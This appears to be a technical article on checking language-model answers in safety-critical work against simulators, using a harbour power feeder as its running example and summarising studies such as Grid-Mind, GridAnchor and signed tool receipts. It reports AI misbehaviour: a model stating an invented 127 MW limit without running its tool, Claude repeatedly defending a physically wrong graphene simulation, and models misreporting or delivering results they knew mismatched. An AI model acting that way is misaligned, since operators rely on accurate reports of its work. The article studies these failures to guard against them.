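Power flowing along a line lowers the voltage at the far end. The drop is approximately

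ΔV = (R · P + X · Q) / V

where R is the line's resistance and X is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from its magnetic field. P is the active power, which does useful work. Q is the reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain magnetic fields in equipment such as motors. Engineers usually write these quantities per unit, as fractions of a reference value. With a reference of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a load of 150 MW is P = 1.5. A voltage of 1 is the network's nominal voltage.

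Suppose the feeder has R = 0.04 and X = 0.06, the substation voltage is 1, and the harbour's loads draw Q = 0.4P. At 150 MW, Q is 0.6 and

ΔV = 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.096

The voltage at the harbour is therefore about 0.904. If the utility requires at least 0.95, 150 MW fails the simulator check, although it passes a comparison with the old manual. The voltage drops by 0.064 for each unit of P and can drop by at most 0.05, so the limit is P = 0.05/0.064 ≈ 0.78, or about 78 MW.

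The manual's figure was reasonable while the other line was in service. If the two lines were identical and shared the load equally, their combined resistance and reactance were half those of a single line. The drop at 150 MW was then 0.048 and the voltage 0.952, just above the minimum. A simulator that still included the removed line would therefore pass 150 MW.

Running the simulation with and without the line can also test claims about cause that are difficult to check from text alone, such as "The voltage is low because the crew removed the line". *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) uses this approach to check explanations of epidemic and supply-chain simulations. The system changes a parameter or an assumption, runs the simulator again and measures how much the output changes. For example, if the explanation is that school closures lowered the infection peak, the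 peak should be higher when the simulation keeps schools open.

The voltage-drop formula is approximate. It ignores the fall in voltage along the line, because V is set to 1, and the small phase difference between the two ends. A full AC power flow solves the exact equations for alternating current. The table compares the two methods for this line alone.

| Load | Voltage, approximate | Voltage, AC power flow |
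|---|---|---|
| 73 MW | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| 78 MW | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| 150 MW | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| 300 MW | 0.808 | 0.714 |

The exact limit is about 73 MW, slightly below the approximate limit of 78 MW. Both limits rule out 150 MW, but an answer of 75 MW would pass the approximate check and fail the exact one. A full power flow also covers the rest of the network, including line loadings and equipment that adjusts the voltage. For example, if capacitors at the harbour supplied all the reactive power, the approximate limit would rise to 125 MW.

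Simulating the claimed load shows whether that load is acceptable, but not whether it is the limit. An answer of 40 MW would pass even though the feeder can carry more. To check a stated limit, the simulator has to search for the largest acceptable load. Bisection does this by halving the range at each step. Starting from a range of 0 to 500 MW, it tries 250 MW (fails), 125 MW (fails), 62.5 MW (passes), 93.75 MW, and so on. Nine runs narrow the range to about 1 MW.

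### Checking an answer or computing it

After such a search, the operator has the simulator's answer and no longer needs the language model's. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) describes a system designed to use a simulator's answers from the start. The language model writes the input for a power-flow solver, runs the solver and reads the quantities it needs from the output.

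Seven models answered 150 multiple-choice questions about one small feeder, with four options per question. They scored 41.3% to 49.3% without the solver and 97.3% to 100% with it. The gains were largest for quantities such as losses and voltages, and small for line data that the prompt already contained.

Eight of the 1,050 answers given with the solver available were wrong. In one case the model never ran the solver. In the other seven, the simulation ran properly but the model misused the results, for example by counting a line's losses at only one end. So even when a simulator produces the answer, the final text still needs to be compared with the simulator's output. The reference answers came from the same solver, so a score of 100% shows that a model reported the solver's results correctly, but not that those results match a real feeder.

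Language models are poor at this kind of checking without a simulator. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 200 questions about power systems, 40 in each of five categories. Two of the researchers graded every answer without knowing which model wrote it.

| Category | Task | All ten models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | calculate a quantity or find the best decision | 31.0% | 60.0% |
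| Network topology | work out which parts connect | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Constraint verification | find violated operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premises | reject invalid assumptions and accept valid ones | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | decline only when information is missing | 58.75% | 87.5% |

The models answered 39.35% of all questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5%. Constraint verification, which is closest to the feeder check, had the lowest average. Chowdhury and colleagues call all the wrong answers hallucination-related failures, without separating invented facts from calculation errors.

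The next experiment tested whether a solver could help GPT-5.4 place one to three small generators on a feeder. The best placement kept power losses low and voltages close to 1. GPT-5.4 proposed placements, the solver scored them, and the model could use the scores in its next round of proposals. Each method that used a solver could test at most ten placements per feeder, across 40 feeders.

| Method | Best placement found | Median time |
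|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round | 42.5% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, two rounds | 55% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds | 70% | 445 s |
| Simple rule and solver | 55% | 0.02 s |

Feedback clearly helped, but even after five rounds the model missed the best placement on 30% of the feeders. The solver can calculate how good a proposed placement is and check whether it meets the limits, but it has to try the alternatives to show that none is better. Still, the five-round results were on average only 2.9% worse than the optimum, compared with 21.8% for the simple rule.

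The researchers found the correct answers by having a program try every combination, at most 2,278 per feeder. This would probably take seconds, judging by the simple rule's speed. For feeders of this size, a full search is faster than GPT-5.4 and always finds the best placement. Giving feedback to a language model makes more sense when there are too many combinations to try.

Some errors need better data instead of a simulation. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified connection data for the networks, its score on the topology questions rose from 70% to 97.5%, and it made no new errors.

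### Making sure the simulation takes place

A model with access to a simulator may still answer without using it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant that assesses how much load or generation a bus can accept. During development, a user asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of a standard 118-bus test network. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without running the search tool, which was about 33 times the computed limit of 3.9 MW.

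Grid-Mind searches by bisection and runs a full assessment at each step. The assessment starts with a power flow calculation, in which voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 and every line must stay within its rating. It then repeats the calculation with one piece of equipment out of service at a time, using looser emergency limits. For solar farms and similar sources, it can add a ten-second simulation of a fault and a check of the network's strength.

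Bisection also assumes that every load below an acceptable one is acceptable. If the results contradict this, Grid-Mind tests a series of loads across the range instead and reports the highest that passed.

Shamseldein added three defences against invented figures.

- Instructions in the prompt forbid the model to give specific values unless they come from a simulation in the conversation or a published standard. The model may still ignore them.
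- Fixed rules recognize questions about capacity and start the search directly, before the language model can answer. If the question lacks necessary details, the system asks for them.
- A scanner looks for phrases such as "127 MW" in the finished answer. If no analytical tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning that the figure has no simulation behind it.

The scanner doesn't compare the figure with the tool's output. If the model ran the search and then reported 39 MW instead of 3.9, the answer would carry no warning. The scanner also recognizes only certain phrasings, so it can miss a figure worded differently.

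To test the second and third defences, Shamseldein put eight capacity questions to each of two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with these defences on and off. The scanner found no invented figures in either condition, because both models ran the search without being forced to. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the defences reduce fabrication, or that the problem has gone away, since a model that invents figures 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight questions. The defences did cut DeepSeek-R1's average time from 94 to 28 seconds.

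In a wider test of 50 requests, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, 84% of the time. Most of its mistakes were unnecessary requests for clarification, which delay users but don't give them a false limit.

### Comparing claims with physics

Grid-Mind's defences mainly ensure that a simulation takes place. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) instead compares every number with measurements and a model of the grid. The system monitors three programs that run a simulated feeder in 15-minute steps. A forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each bus, and an estimator calculates the voltages. A dispatcher then decides how to use the batteries and how much renewable generation to curtail (switch off). Only the dispatcher is a language model, a tiny one with 0.83 million parameters.

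Each claim consists of a value and the program, quantity, place and time it belongs to. A claim counts as a hallucination if its value differs from the true value in the simulation by more than a tolerance, such as 0.01 for a voltage or 10% of a device's rating for active power. An action counts as a hallucination if it breaks a device's limits, or if it pushes a voltage clearly out of range when a safe action was available. An action also counts if the dispatcher misstates its effects or writes it in an unreadable form.

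GridAnchor may have to decide before the true value is known, so it calculates residuals, which are mismatches that should be close to zero if the claims agree with each other, with the meters and with a linear approximation of the power flow. Suppose the forecaster predicts a load of 150 MW at the harbour and the estimator gives a voltage of 0.96. The linear approximation gives a voltage of 0.904 for that load, so the residual is 0.056, more than five times the tolerance. At least one claim must be wrong, and other residuals can help identify it. One compares the total claimed load with the power measured at the substation, and another compares each claim with its recent values.

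A small neural network takes the claims and residuals and scores each claim. Bahi and Masrur trained it on eight types of simulated errors, including wrong units, reversed signs, swapped buses, outdated values and slow drifts.

GridAnchor then uses conformal prediction to turn each score into a p-value, which shows how unusual the score would be for a correct claim:

p = (1 + number of correct claims that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

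Here n is the number of correct claims of the same kind in the calibration data. If 4 out of 999 such claims score at least as high, p is 0.005.

GridAnchor uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide which claims to flag. It sorts the m p-values from one time step, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.1 × i/m, and flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. With ten claims, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the two smallest p-values are 0.004 and 0.015 and the rest are above 0.1, it flags two claims. Under its assumptions, which include independent claims, the procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged claims to at most 10%.

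To repair flagged messages, GridAnchor first replaces each flagged forecast with the last value that passed. It then reruns the estimator and substitutes its own reconstructions for any estimates that are still flagged. Next, it requests a new action from the dispatcher. If it flags the dispatcher's new message too, an optimizer changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep the predicted voltages in range, with a safety margin of 0.0067.

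For the harbour feeder, this margin would require a predicted voltage of at least 0.9567, which would reduce a proposed load of 150 MW to about 68 MW. The exact voltage at 68 MW is 0.954, so in this case the margin covers the approximation's error.

### How well GridAnchor worked

The table compares GridAnchor with other detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Bahi and Masrur inserted hallucinations into some messages, and these caused more hallucinations downstream. Only 3.7% of the messages contained either kind, so random scores would give an area of about 0.037.

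| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Estimates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency with tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |

The autoencoder, a neural network that learns what normal messages look like, was the best of the six ordinary baselines. The difference between GridAnchor's score of 0.846 and the autoencoder's 0.837 is within the confidence interval, so the test doesn't show that GridAnchor is better overall. The self-consistency check compares each message with the outputs of several independently trained forecasters and estimators and with several samples from the dispatcher. When it also had the tolerances that define a hallucination, it scored 0.874. GridAnchor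 was trained on labels based on these tolerances, which gave it an advantage over the ordinary baselines. GridAnchor's clearest strength is judging actions.

A digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a real system, ran an AC power flow using the forecaster's predictions and the dispatcher's action, then flagged estimates and actions that contradicted the result. It did little better than chance at checking forecasts because it used them as inputs. A check on the feeder would have the same problem if the simulator took its load or line data from the answer under test.

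GridAnchor mostly missed outdated values that were consistent with each other, such as a complete set of readings from an hour or a day earlier, scoring only 0.224 on them. Such values may leave almost no residual, so a system needs another way to detect them, such as recomputing the forecast. The old manual's 150 MW is easier to detect because it clearly conflicts with the present network.

The programs also made errors that had not been inserted. The forecaster exceeded the tolerance on about 0.5% of its load claims, and GridAnchor flagged only 27% of these errors. When natural errors counted as hallucinations, GridAnchor's overall score fell from 0.846 to 0.457, and the autoencoder's fell to 0.489. A forecast error at one bus barely affects the feeder's measurements, so the residuals contain little information about it.

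When no errors had been inserted, the false-alarm rate was 5.07%, close to the 5% target. But when one claim was wrong, its residuals also made correct claims look suspicious. The false-alarm rate for those correct claims rose to 16.7%, and 47% of the flags in these episodes were false, against a target of 10%. An operator could usually trust an alarm about a whole message, but not a flag on a particular claim.

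In a second experiment, GridAnchor could repair the actions before they took effect. The table shows averages over three runs of 16 simulated days.

| Protection | Voltages out of range | Hallucinated actions carried out | Renewable energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Digital twin with GridAnchor's repairs | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
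| Safety filter on every action | 0% | 0 | 50.0 MWh |

In the worst unprotected case, a unit error by the dispatcher raised the voltage at seven buses to as much as 1.067, above the limit of 1.05. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage at that step was 1.043.

The digital twin did almost as well as GridAnchor here despite its poor detection score, and the difference was not significant. One reason is that only three of the 257 episodes with errors inserted into the forecaster or estimator led to an unsafe action. Another is that both systems used the same repair procedure. For a utility that only wants to prevent unsafe actions, a simple simulation with a good repair step may be enough.

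The repair margin also had to reflect actual operation. Bahi and Masrur first calculated a margin of 0.0017 from clean voltage estimates, but it covered only 33% of the errors when the system made repairs during calibration runs. They then used those runs to calculate a larger margin of 0.0067, which covered 95.6% of the errors on the test days. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers inserted the errors, and a large language model in a control room may make different ones.

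### Feedback from a digital twin

A simulator can also help a language model revise a plan. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) describe a system that plans the recovery of a computer network after an attack. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time left to recover. One example is patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

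The language model proposes three actions and predicts the remaining recovery time after each, T₁ to T₃. The system measures how closely the predictions agree:

λ = exp(−0.9 × average of (T_i − T_mean)²)

If λ is above 0.9, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and either tests the best candidate in a digital twin or asks an expert, then gives the result to the model for another attempt. Three predictions of 5 give λ = 1. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give 0.82, so even this small disagreement triggers feedback.

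Reserving the simulator for doubtful cases saves computing time but, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats. If the model makes the same wrong prediction for all three actions, λ is 1 and the system never runs the simulator.

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold with 100 examples in which the model's preferred action was hallucinated. On average, the threshold should let through at most 5% of such actions. The share of chosen actions that are hallucinated can exceed 5%, because it also depends on how often the model proposes hallucinated actions. Each new attempt also gives a hallucinated action another chance to pass. If three attempts in a row were hallucinated and independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 14%.

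In tests on logs from 25 incidents, the system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for the best of three larger general models. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. However, the feedback in these experiments was a written explanation of why an action would or wouldn't work. The results therefore show the value of accurate feedback, but not how well a digital twin provides it.

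*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a system that uses a digital twin both to choose a strategy and to verify the language model's commands. Across three attack scenarios on a testbed, the system recovered the network about 90% of the time, a rate 33.6% higher than leading general models achieved. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of verifying commands. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a related system that also replays the suspected attack in the twin to correct the model's account of what happened.

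### Medicine and aviation

There is less evidence from medicine and aviation, and most of it concerns related tasks. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model recommends insulin doses, and a separate program applies fixed rules that limit the dose based on the insulin still active in the body, how fast glucose is changing and the patient's permitted doses. These rules can block an excessive dose, but they don't simulate its effect on the patient.

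*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes a simulation that ran two versions of insulin-dosing software on 30 virtual patients, including children and adolescents, for 14 simulated days. Both versions were tested with the same meals and sensor noise, so any difference in glucose came from the software. The experiment tested a software update, but a similar simulator could test a dose that a language model proposed.

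*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports that additional training reduced near mid-air collisions between simulated drones controlled by language models. The simulator measured how safely the models flew overall, but did not check each manoeuvre before the drone carried it out.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly an assistant warned of conflicts on a simulated runway. The first warning took about 7.7 seconds on average, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9 seconds. A simulator check on each warning would add to this delay. GridAnchor's checks and repairs took only about 9 milliseconds per step, but they used a linear model of a feeder. A simulation of moving aircraft could take longer.

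## What a passed simulation does not prove

Suppose an assistant recommends a load for the harbour feeder, runs a power flow and reports that the voltage stays above the utility's minimum of 0.95. An operator who then raises the load is relying on an argument like this:

1. The simulation's inputs match the recommendation.
2. The simulator uses the right equations and solves them correctly.
3. Its data match the present network.
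4. The simulated conditions cover what will happen.
5. The assistant reports the result truthfully.
6. So the recommendation is safe.

A passed simulation doesn't prove any of the five premises. In each row of the table, one premise is false and the other four are true. The actual voltages come from a full AC power flow for the one remaining line.

| False premise | What went wrong | Load | Voltage in the answer | Actual voltage |
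|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the input file leaves out the harbour's reactive power | 110 MW | 0.951 | 0.922 |
| Equations | the simulator uses the approximate formula | 78 MW | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Data | the network file still contains the removed line | 140 MW | 0.952 | 0.898 |
| Conditions | the substation voltage falls to 0.98 | 70 MW | 0.952 | 0.931 |
| Report | the assistant miscopies 0.941 | 85 MW | 0.951 | 0.941 |

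If each premise held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 77%.

### From request to inputs

A language model that writes a simulator's input file can produce a correctly formatted file that describes the wrong experiment. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) studied this in *Reliability by Architecture*, using carbon dioxide (CO₂) storage problems and GEOS, a simulator of underground fluid flow and rock deformation. In their system, the language model interprets the request, writes the parts of the file that no fixed rule covers, and proposes repairs after a failure. Deterministic code, which always turns the same input into the same output, calculates quantities such as starting pressures and well settings, and compares the file and the results with the request.

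The system's components were added one at a time, and each version attempted two problems ten times each. One problem was a rising plume of CO₂ and the other a pair of wells. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the files. The system accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

| Version | Files with a valid format | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
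| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that calculates the physical set-up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the third version, all ten plume simulations had the wrong initial pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten well simulations had the wrong well pressures. The corrections to the file's structure mattered once the code calculated the set-up; of 20 saved files, the system accepted 9 without them and all 20 with them.

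The 20 out of 20 result comes from the same two problems the team had used to develop the code. Engineers would have to write and test new rules for an unfamiliar request.

An error during development shows why the comparison with the request is necessary. The request was to inject 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The language model wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. The mass-balance check passed because the stored CO₂ matched the amount the simulation had injected. Comparing the rate and dates with the request catches this error.

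Having another language model review the inputs worked less well. Taverniers and colleagues gave this model 12 valid files and 12 copies that each contradicted one requirement. It found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. The team left the model reviewer out of its main system.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which tests whether they are the right equations for the purpose. Validation compares the program's results with the real system. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache, who described verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations".

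Verification often uses a problem with a known exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues had GEOS calculate how water drains from a column of saturated material under a load. With a finer grid and shorter time steps, the largest pressure error fell from 1.05% to 0.33%. This shows that GEOS solves the equations for this problem well, but not that those equations describe a particular storage site.

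Validation depends on the intended use. The approximate voltage formula may be good enough for a first look at a new connection, but not for setting the harbour feeder's limit, which it puts 5 MW too high. A full AC power flow could predict steady voltages well, but not what happens in the first seconds after a fault, which it doesn't model. *From FAIR to CURE* (2025), a set of guidelines for biological models, treats validation as a measure of confidence rather than an absolute statement of truth. The amount of testing should also reflect the stakes. A standard described in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) bases it on how much the model influences a decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

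A simulation can match measurements, the usual evidence that it is valid, and still break the laws of physics. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, had language models build simulations of devices from descriptions and measurements. One accepted simulation, of a battery-driven motor, reproduced the measured current and speed almost to within the sensor noise and passed five further experiments that the language model had not seen. But in one experiment the simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

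In a real motor of this kind, the same constant relates speed to induced voltage and current to torque. The language model had fitted two different constants, 0.614 and 1.158. Errors in the battery's values compensated for the mismatch, so more measurements of current and speed would not have revealed it. Comparing the power entering and leaving the motor revealed it immediately.

### A result that was 200 times too fast

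Conservation checks can also miss serious errors. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher who used GPT and Claude to simulate the growth of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. Methane flows over the hot foil in a furnace and leaves carbon behind. The researcher had no training in fluid mechanics and had never used the simulation software. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, neither model produced one that converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, with a numerical test at the end of each.

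In the last stage, Claude Opus 4.6 had to model the coverage θ, the share of the foil that graphene covers. Deposition should slow as the foil fills, so its rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), which Claude left out. A later version included the factor but inverted the formula for gas density, and coverage reached 98.5% within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was correct almost to the computer's rounding error.

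Claude defended the result using the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas flow supplies material. When the researcher questioned the result again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and after a third prompt it gave a different argument for the same conclusion. All three arguments sounded like competent physics, but none revealed the error in the formula.

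The researcher found the errors by comparing the equations term by term with published rate formulas. In the same audit, the researcher also found a methane concentration fixed at its inlet value, a molar mass in the wrong units, and a reaction that had no working connection to the gas.

A short calculation would have revealed the problem earlier. A full layer of graphene contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre. The paper's deposition rate for this model is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kg of methane per square metre per second, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles. At that rate, a full layer takes about 90 seconds to form, not half a second. A mass balance can't reveal this discrepancy, because a reaction can conserve mass at any speed.

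Chiang and He call such a simulation, which converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics, a false summit. In another false summit, both models used a transport equation that fails when gas density varies, although heating cut the density to about a quarter. The error made methane seem to disappear near the foil, much as it would in a real reaction. Running the simulation with all reactions switched off reveals the error, because the methane should then stay constant.

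Giving the language models explicit instructions from the literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. But Claude had these instructions when it repeatedly defended the wrong result. The study covers one researcher and one process, so it can't show how common such episodes are. The final simulation model passes its conservation tests, but no one calibrated its reaction rates against measured growth, so it isn't yet validated for predicting how fast graphene grows in that furnace.

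### Data from the present plant

Correct equations still give wrong answers if a number in the input is wrong. In the graphene project, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The test for that stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, which is true for any inlet speed. The error remained through 13 more prompts. The researcher could have caught it at once by calculating the speed from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and width of the tube.

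*Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper on the philosophy of simulation, cites a definition of verification that includes checking the input data for each simulation. A program that has passed its tests therefore needs a new check whenever its input data change, or when the plant changes but the data stay the same.

For the harbour feeder, the utility could compare the simulator's voltage with a meter reading. At a load of 60 MW, the simulator gives 0.980 if its network file still contains the removed line, while the meter at the harbour should read about 0.960. This gap would show the utility that something is wrong before anyone raises the load. The meter reading has to be current, because old data can be consistent with each other, as were the outdated readings that GridAnchor mostly missed.

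### Past data and new interventions

A simulator can match every past measurement and still mispredict the effect of a change. Suppose the utility estimates the lines' resistance R and reactance X from years of voltage readings taken while both lines were in service. The readings depend only on the lines' combined values. All three estimates below fit the readings equally well, but under the approximate formula they give very different limits once the second line is gone.

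| Harbour feeder | Second line | Limit after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0.03, X = 0.045 | R = 0.06, X = 0.09 | 104 MW |
| R = 0.04, X = 0.06 | R = 0.04, X = 0.06 | 78 MW |
| R = 0.06, X = 0.09 | R = 0.03, X = 0.045 | 52 MW |

More readings of the same kind wouldn't help. The utility would need to measure the power on each line separately, or switch one line off briefly and watch the voltage.

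Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, measured this problem in simulators that language models wrote for factories, computer clusters, pharmacies and loan offices. The usual test, the history check, is whether a simulator reproduces recorded outcomes. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form, so one program that ignored the recorded times and always used one day passed with a perfect score. For an applicant who finished in one second, its prediction was a full day late.

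The software, Vouch, runs a test aimed at the change in the question. For the loan question, it might add an hour to another applicant's form, which should change that applicant's results but nothing that happened earlier. These tests rely on the written rules of the process, so they don't need the correct answer. Vouch also runs the history check, and it withholds an answer if any test fails or if it can't test that kind of change.

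The table covers 62 programs written by Claude models and 7,056 combinations of program and question. The first row shows the platforms' own checks, which accept or reject a whole program.

| Check | Answers released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and generic tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

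The generic tests also changed inputs, but not necessarily the kind in the question, and they found almost nothing new. Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came after a change in the probability that a case would take one route rather than another, which had never varied in the records. In one question about a loan, six programs repeated the recorded finishing time of about 13 hours, when the correct answer was about 58 hours.

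Vouch rejected 7.1% of correct answers. It helped mainly on one of the three platforms, where it left no wrong answers, compared with 202 for the history check alone. On the other two, the history check alone left as few errors as Vouch did. Claude models also helped write the reference simulators, so a misunderstanding shared by the simulators and the tested programs would not show up as an error.

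Vouch did not help when the rules themselves changed. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team, 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong. Every program failed the history check under the new rules, so Vouch released no answers. This was safe, but a utility that had just removed a line would also have no simulated answers when it most needed them.

Even a simulator that handles changes correctly can only test the conditions someone gives it. A network with 200 lines has 200 possible single outages but 19,900 possible pairs. If 300 scenarios drawn at random from real operating conditions all pass, the utility can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such conditions would fail. That bound doesn't cover conditions the sample excludes, such as a heatwave worse than any on record.

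A faulty simulation can also pass because the simulated period is too short. In a test by Taverniers and colleagues, the rock layer meant to seal in the CO₂ had the same permeability as the storage rock, so it could not act as a seal. With the input checks switched off, the simulation passed because the error had not noticeably changed the measured outputs by the end of the simulated period.

### Signed tool records

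An operator usually reads the assistant's account of a simulation rather than the simulation's output. The account may misstate the result of a real run or describe a run that never took place. Grid-Mind's language model, for example, gave a limit of 127 MW without running the search. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes a check for both errors.

When the language model requests a tool, separate software runs the tool and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, important values from the output, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model can't read, so the model can't forge a receipt. The model cites a receipt for each claim in its answer, and a program compares the claim with the receipt. If the receipt gives a voltage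 of 0.941 and the answer gives 0.951, the program raises an alarm.

Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with deliberately inserted errors, 200 of each type, and 600 answers without errors.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| Claim that a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Wrong value from the output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
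| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Source that the assistant never opened | 78.4% |

The false-alarm rate was 4%, and the check added about 12 milliseconds. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%. Errors that real assistants make may be harder to detect than inserted ones. The published signature formula covers the hashes but not the values copied from the output, although the text implies that it covers both. A utility that adopted the design should sign those values as well.

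A receipt shows that a tool ran and what it returned. If the network file still contains the removed line, the simulator does return 0.952 for 140 MW, and an answer that quotes this figure passes. Basu states that receipts test neither the tool's output nor the assistant's reasoning from it. If the hash of the input covers the network file, it can still help an investigator by showing which version the simulator used.

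An accurate report may not prevent a bad decision either. In Frochte and Schmidt's study, 40 of the models that failed the accuracy test had already missed the target on the data used to fit them. In about half of these cases, the language model mentioned the mismatch in its report but delivered the fitted model anyway.

### Claims that no simulator can test

Many claims in safety-critical work aren't about how a physical system behaves.

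| Claim | What could test it |
|---|---|
| The regulations require a voltage of at least 0.95 | the current text of the regulations, or a lawyer |
| The patient reported that the pain began on Tuesday | a recording or transcript, or the patient |
| The crew removed the line on 3 March | the work log, or the crew |
| The manual gives the feeder's capacity as 150 MW | the manual |
| The utility should cut power to the harbour before the hospital | a decision by the people responsible |

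Text-level checks are the right tool for the claim about the manual, because it is a claim about what the manual says. They can also help with the first three claims if the system has the right documents. The last claim is a judgement about priorities. A simulation can't settle it, but can inform it by estimating how long each outage would last.

Mistakes about such claims can also undermine a simulator check, because the pass mark comes from outside the simulation. If an assistant misreads the regulations and sets the minimum voltage at 0.90, the power-flow check will pass loads up to about 137 MW instead of 73 MW, even though every calculation is correct. A glucose simulator can predict the effect of an insulin dose after a meal, but it relies on the patient's notes for whether the patient has eaten. If the notes wrongly record a meal, the simulator may pass a dangerous dose.

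Some sentences combine both kinds of claim. "The regulations allow 70 MW at the harbour" depends on the regulations' minimum voltage and on the voltage at that load. The system has to split the sentence, then check the minimum voltage against the regulations and the voltage at 70 MW with a power flow.

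## Combining the checks in a safety-critical system

A utility could run several text-level checks and a simulation on every answer. The usual argument for combining checks is that their miss rates multiply. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

Independence is the weak premise. Engineers who design redundant equipment allow for shared causes with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each component's failures that affect all the components at once. For k checks that each miss a share p of the errors, a simple version of the model gives

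P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers errors that every check misses independently. The table uses p = 0.2.

| Number of checks | Missed if β = 0 | Missed if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

With β = 0.3, the second check is still worthwhile, but a third and fourth add little because the total can't fall below βp = 6%.

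*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies this model to groups of language-model agents that vote, and adds a second lower limit because the step that combines the votes can fail, and extra agents can't compensate for that. Similarly, a fault in the software that collects the utility's check results could release an answer that every check had rejected.

Nobody has measured β for the checks in this example. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a rough value of 0.46 for AI reviewers from a finding that nine language-model judges counted as only about two independent votes. At that value, two checks that each miss 20% would together miss about 10%.

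### Where shared misses come from

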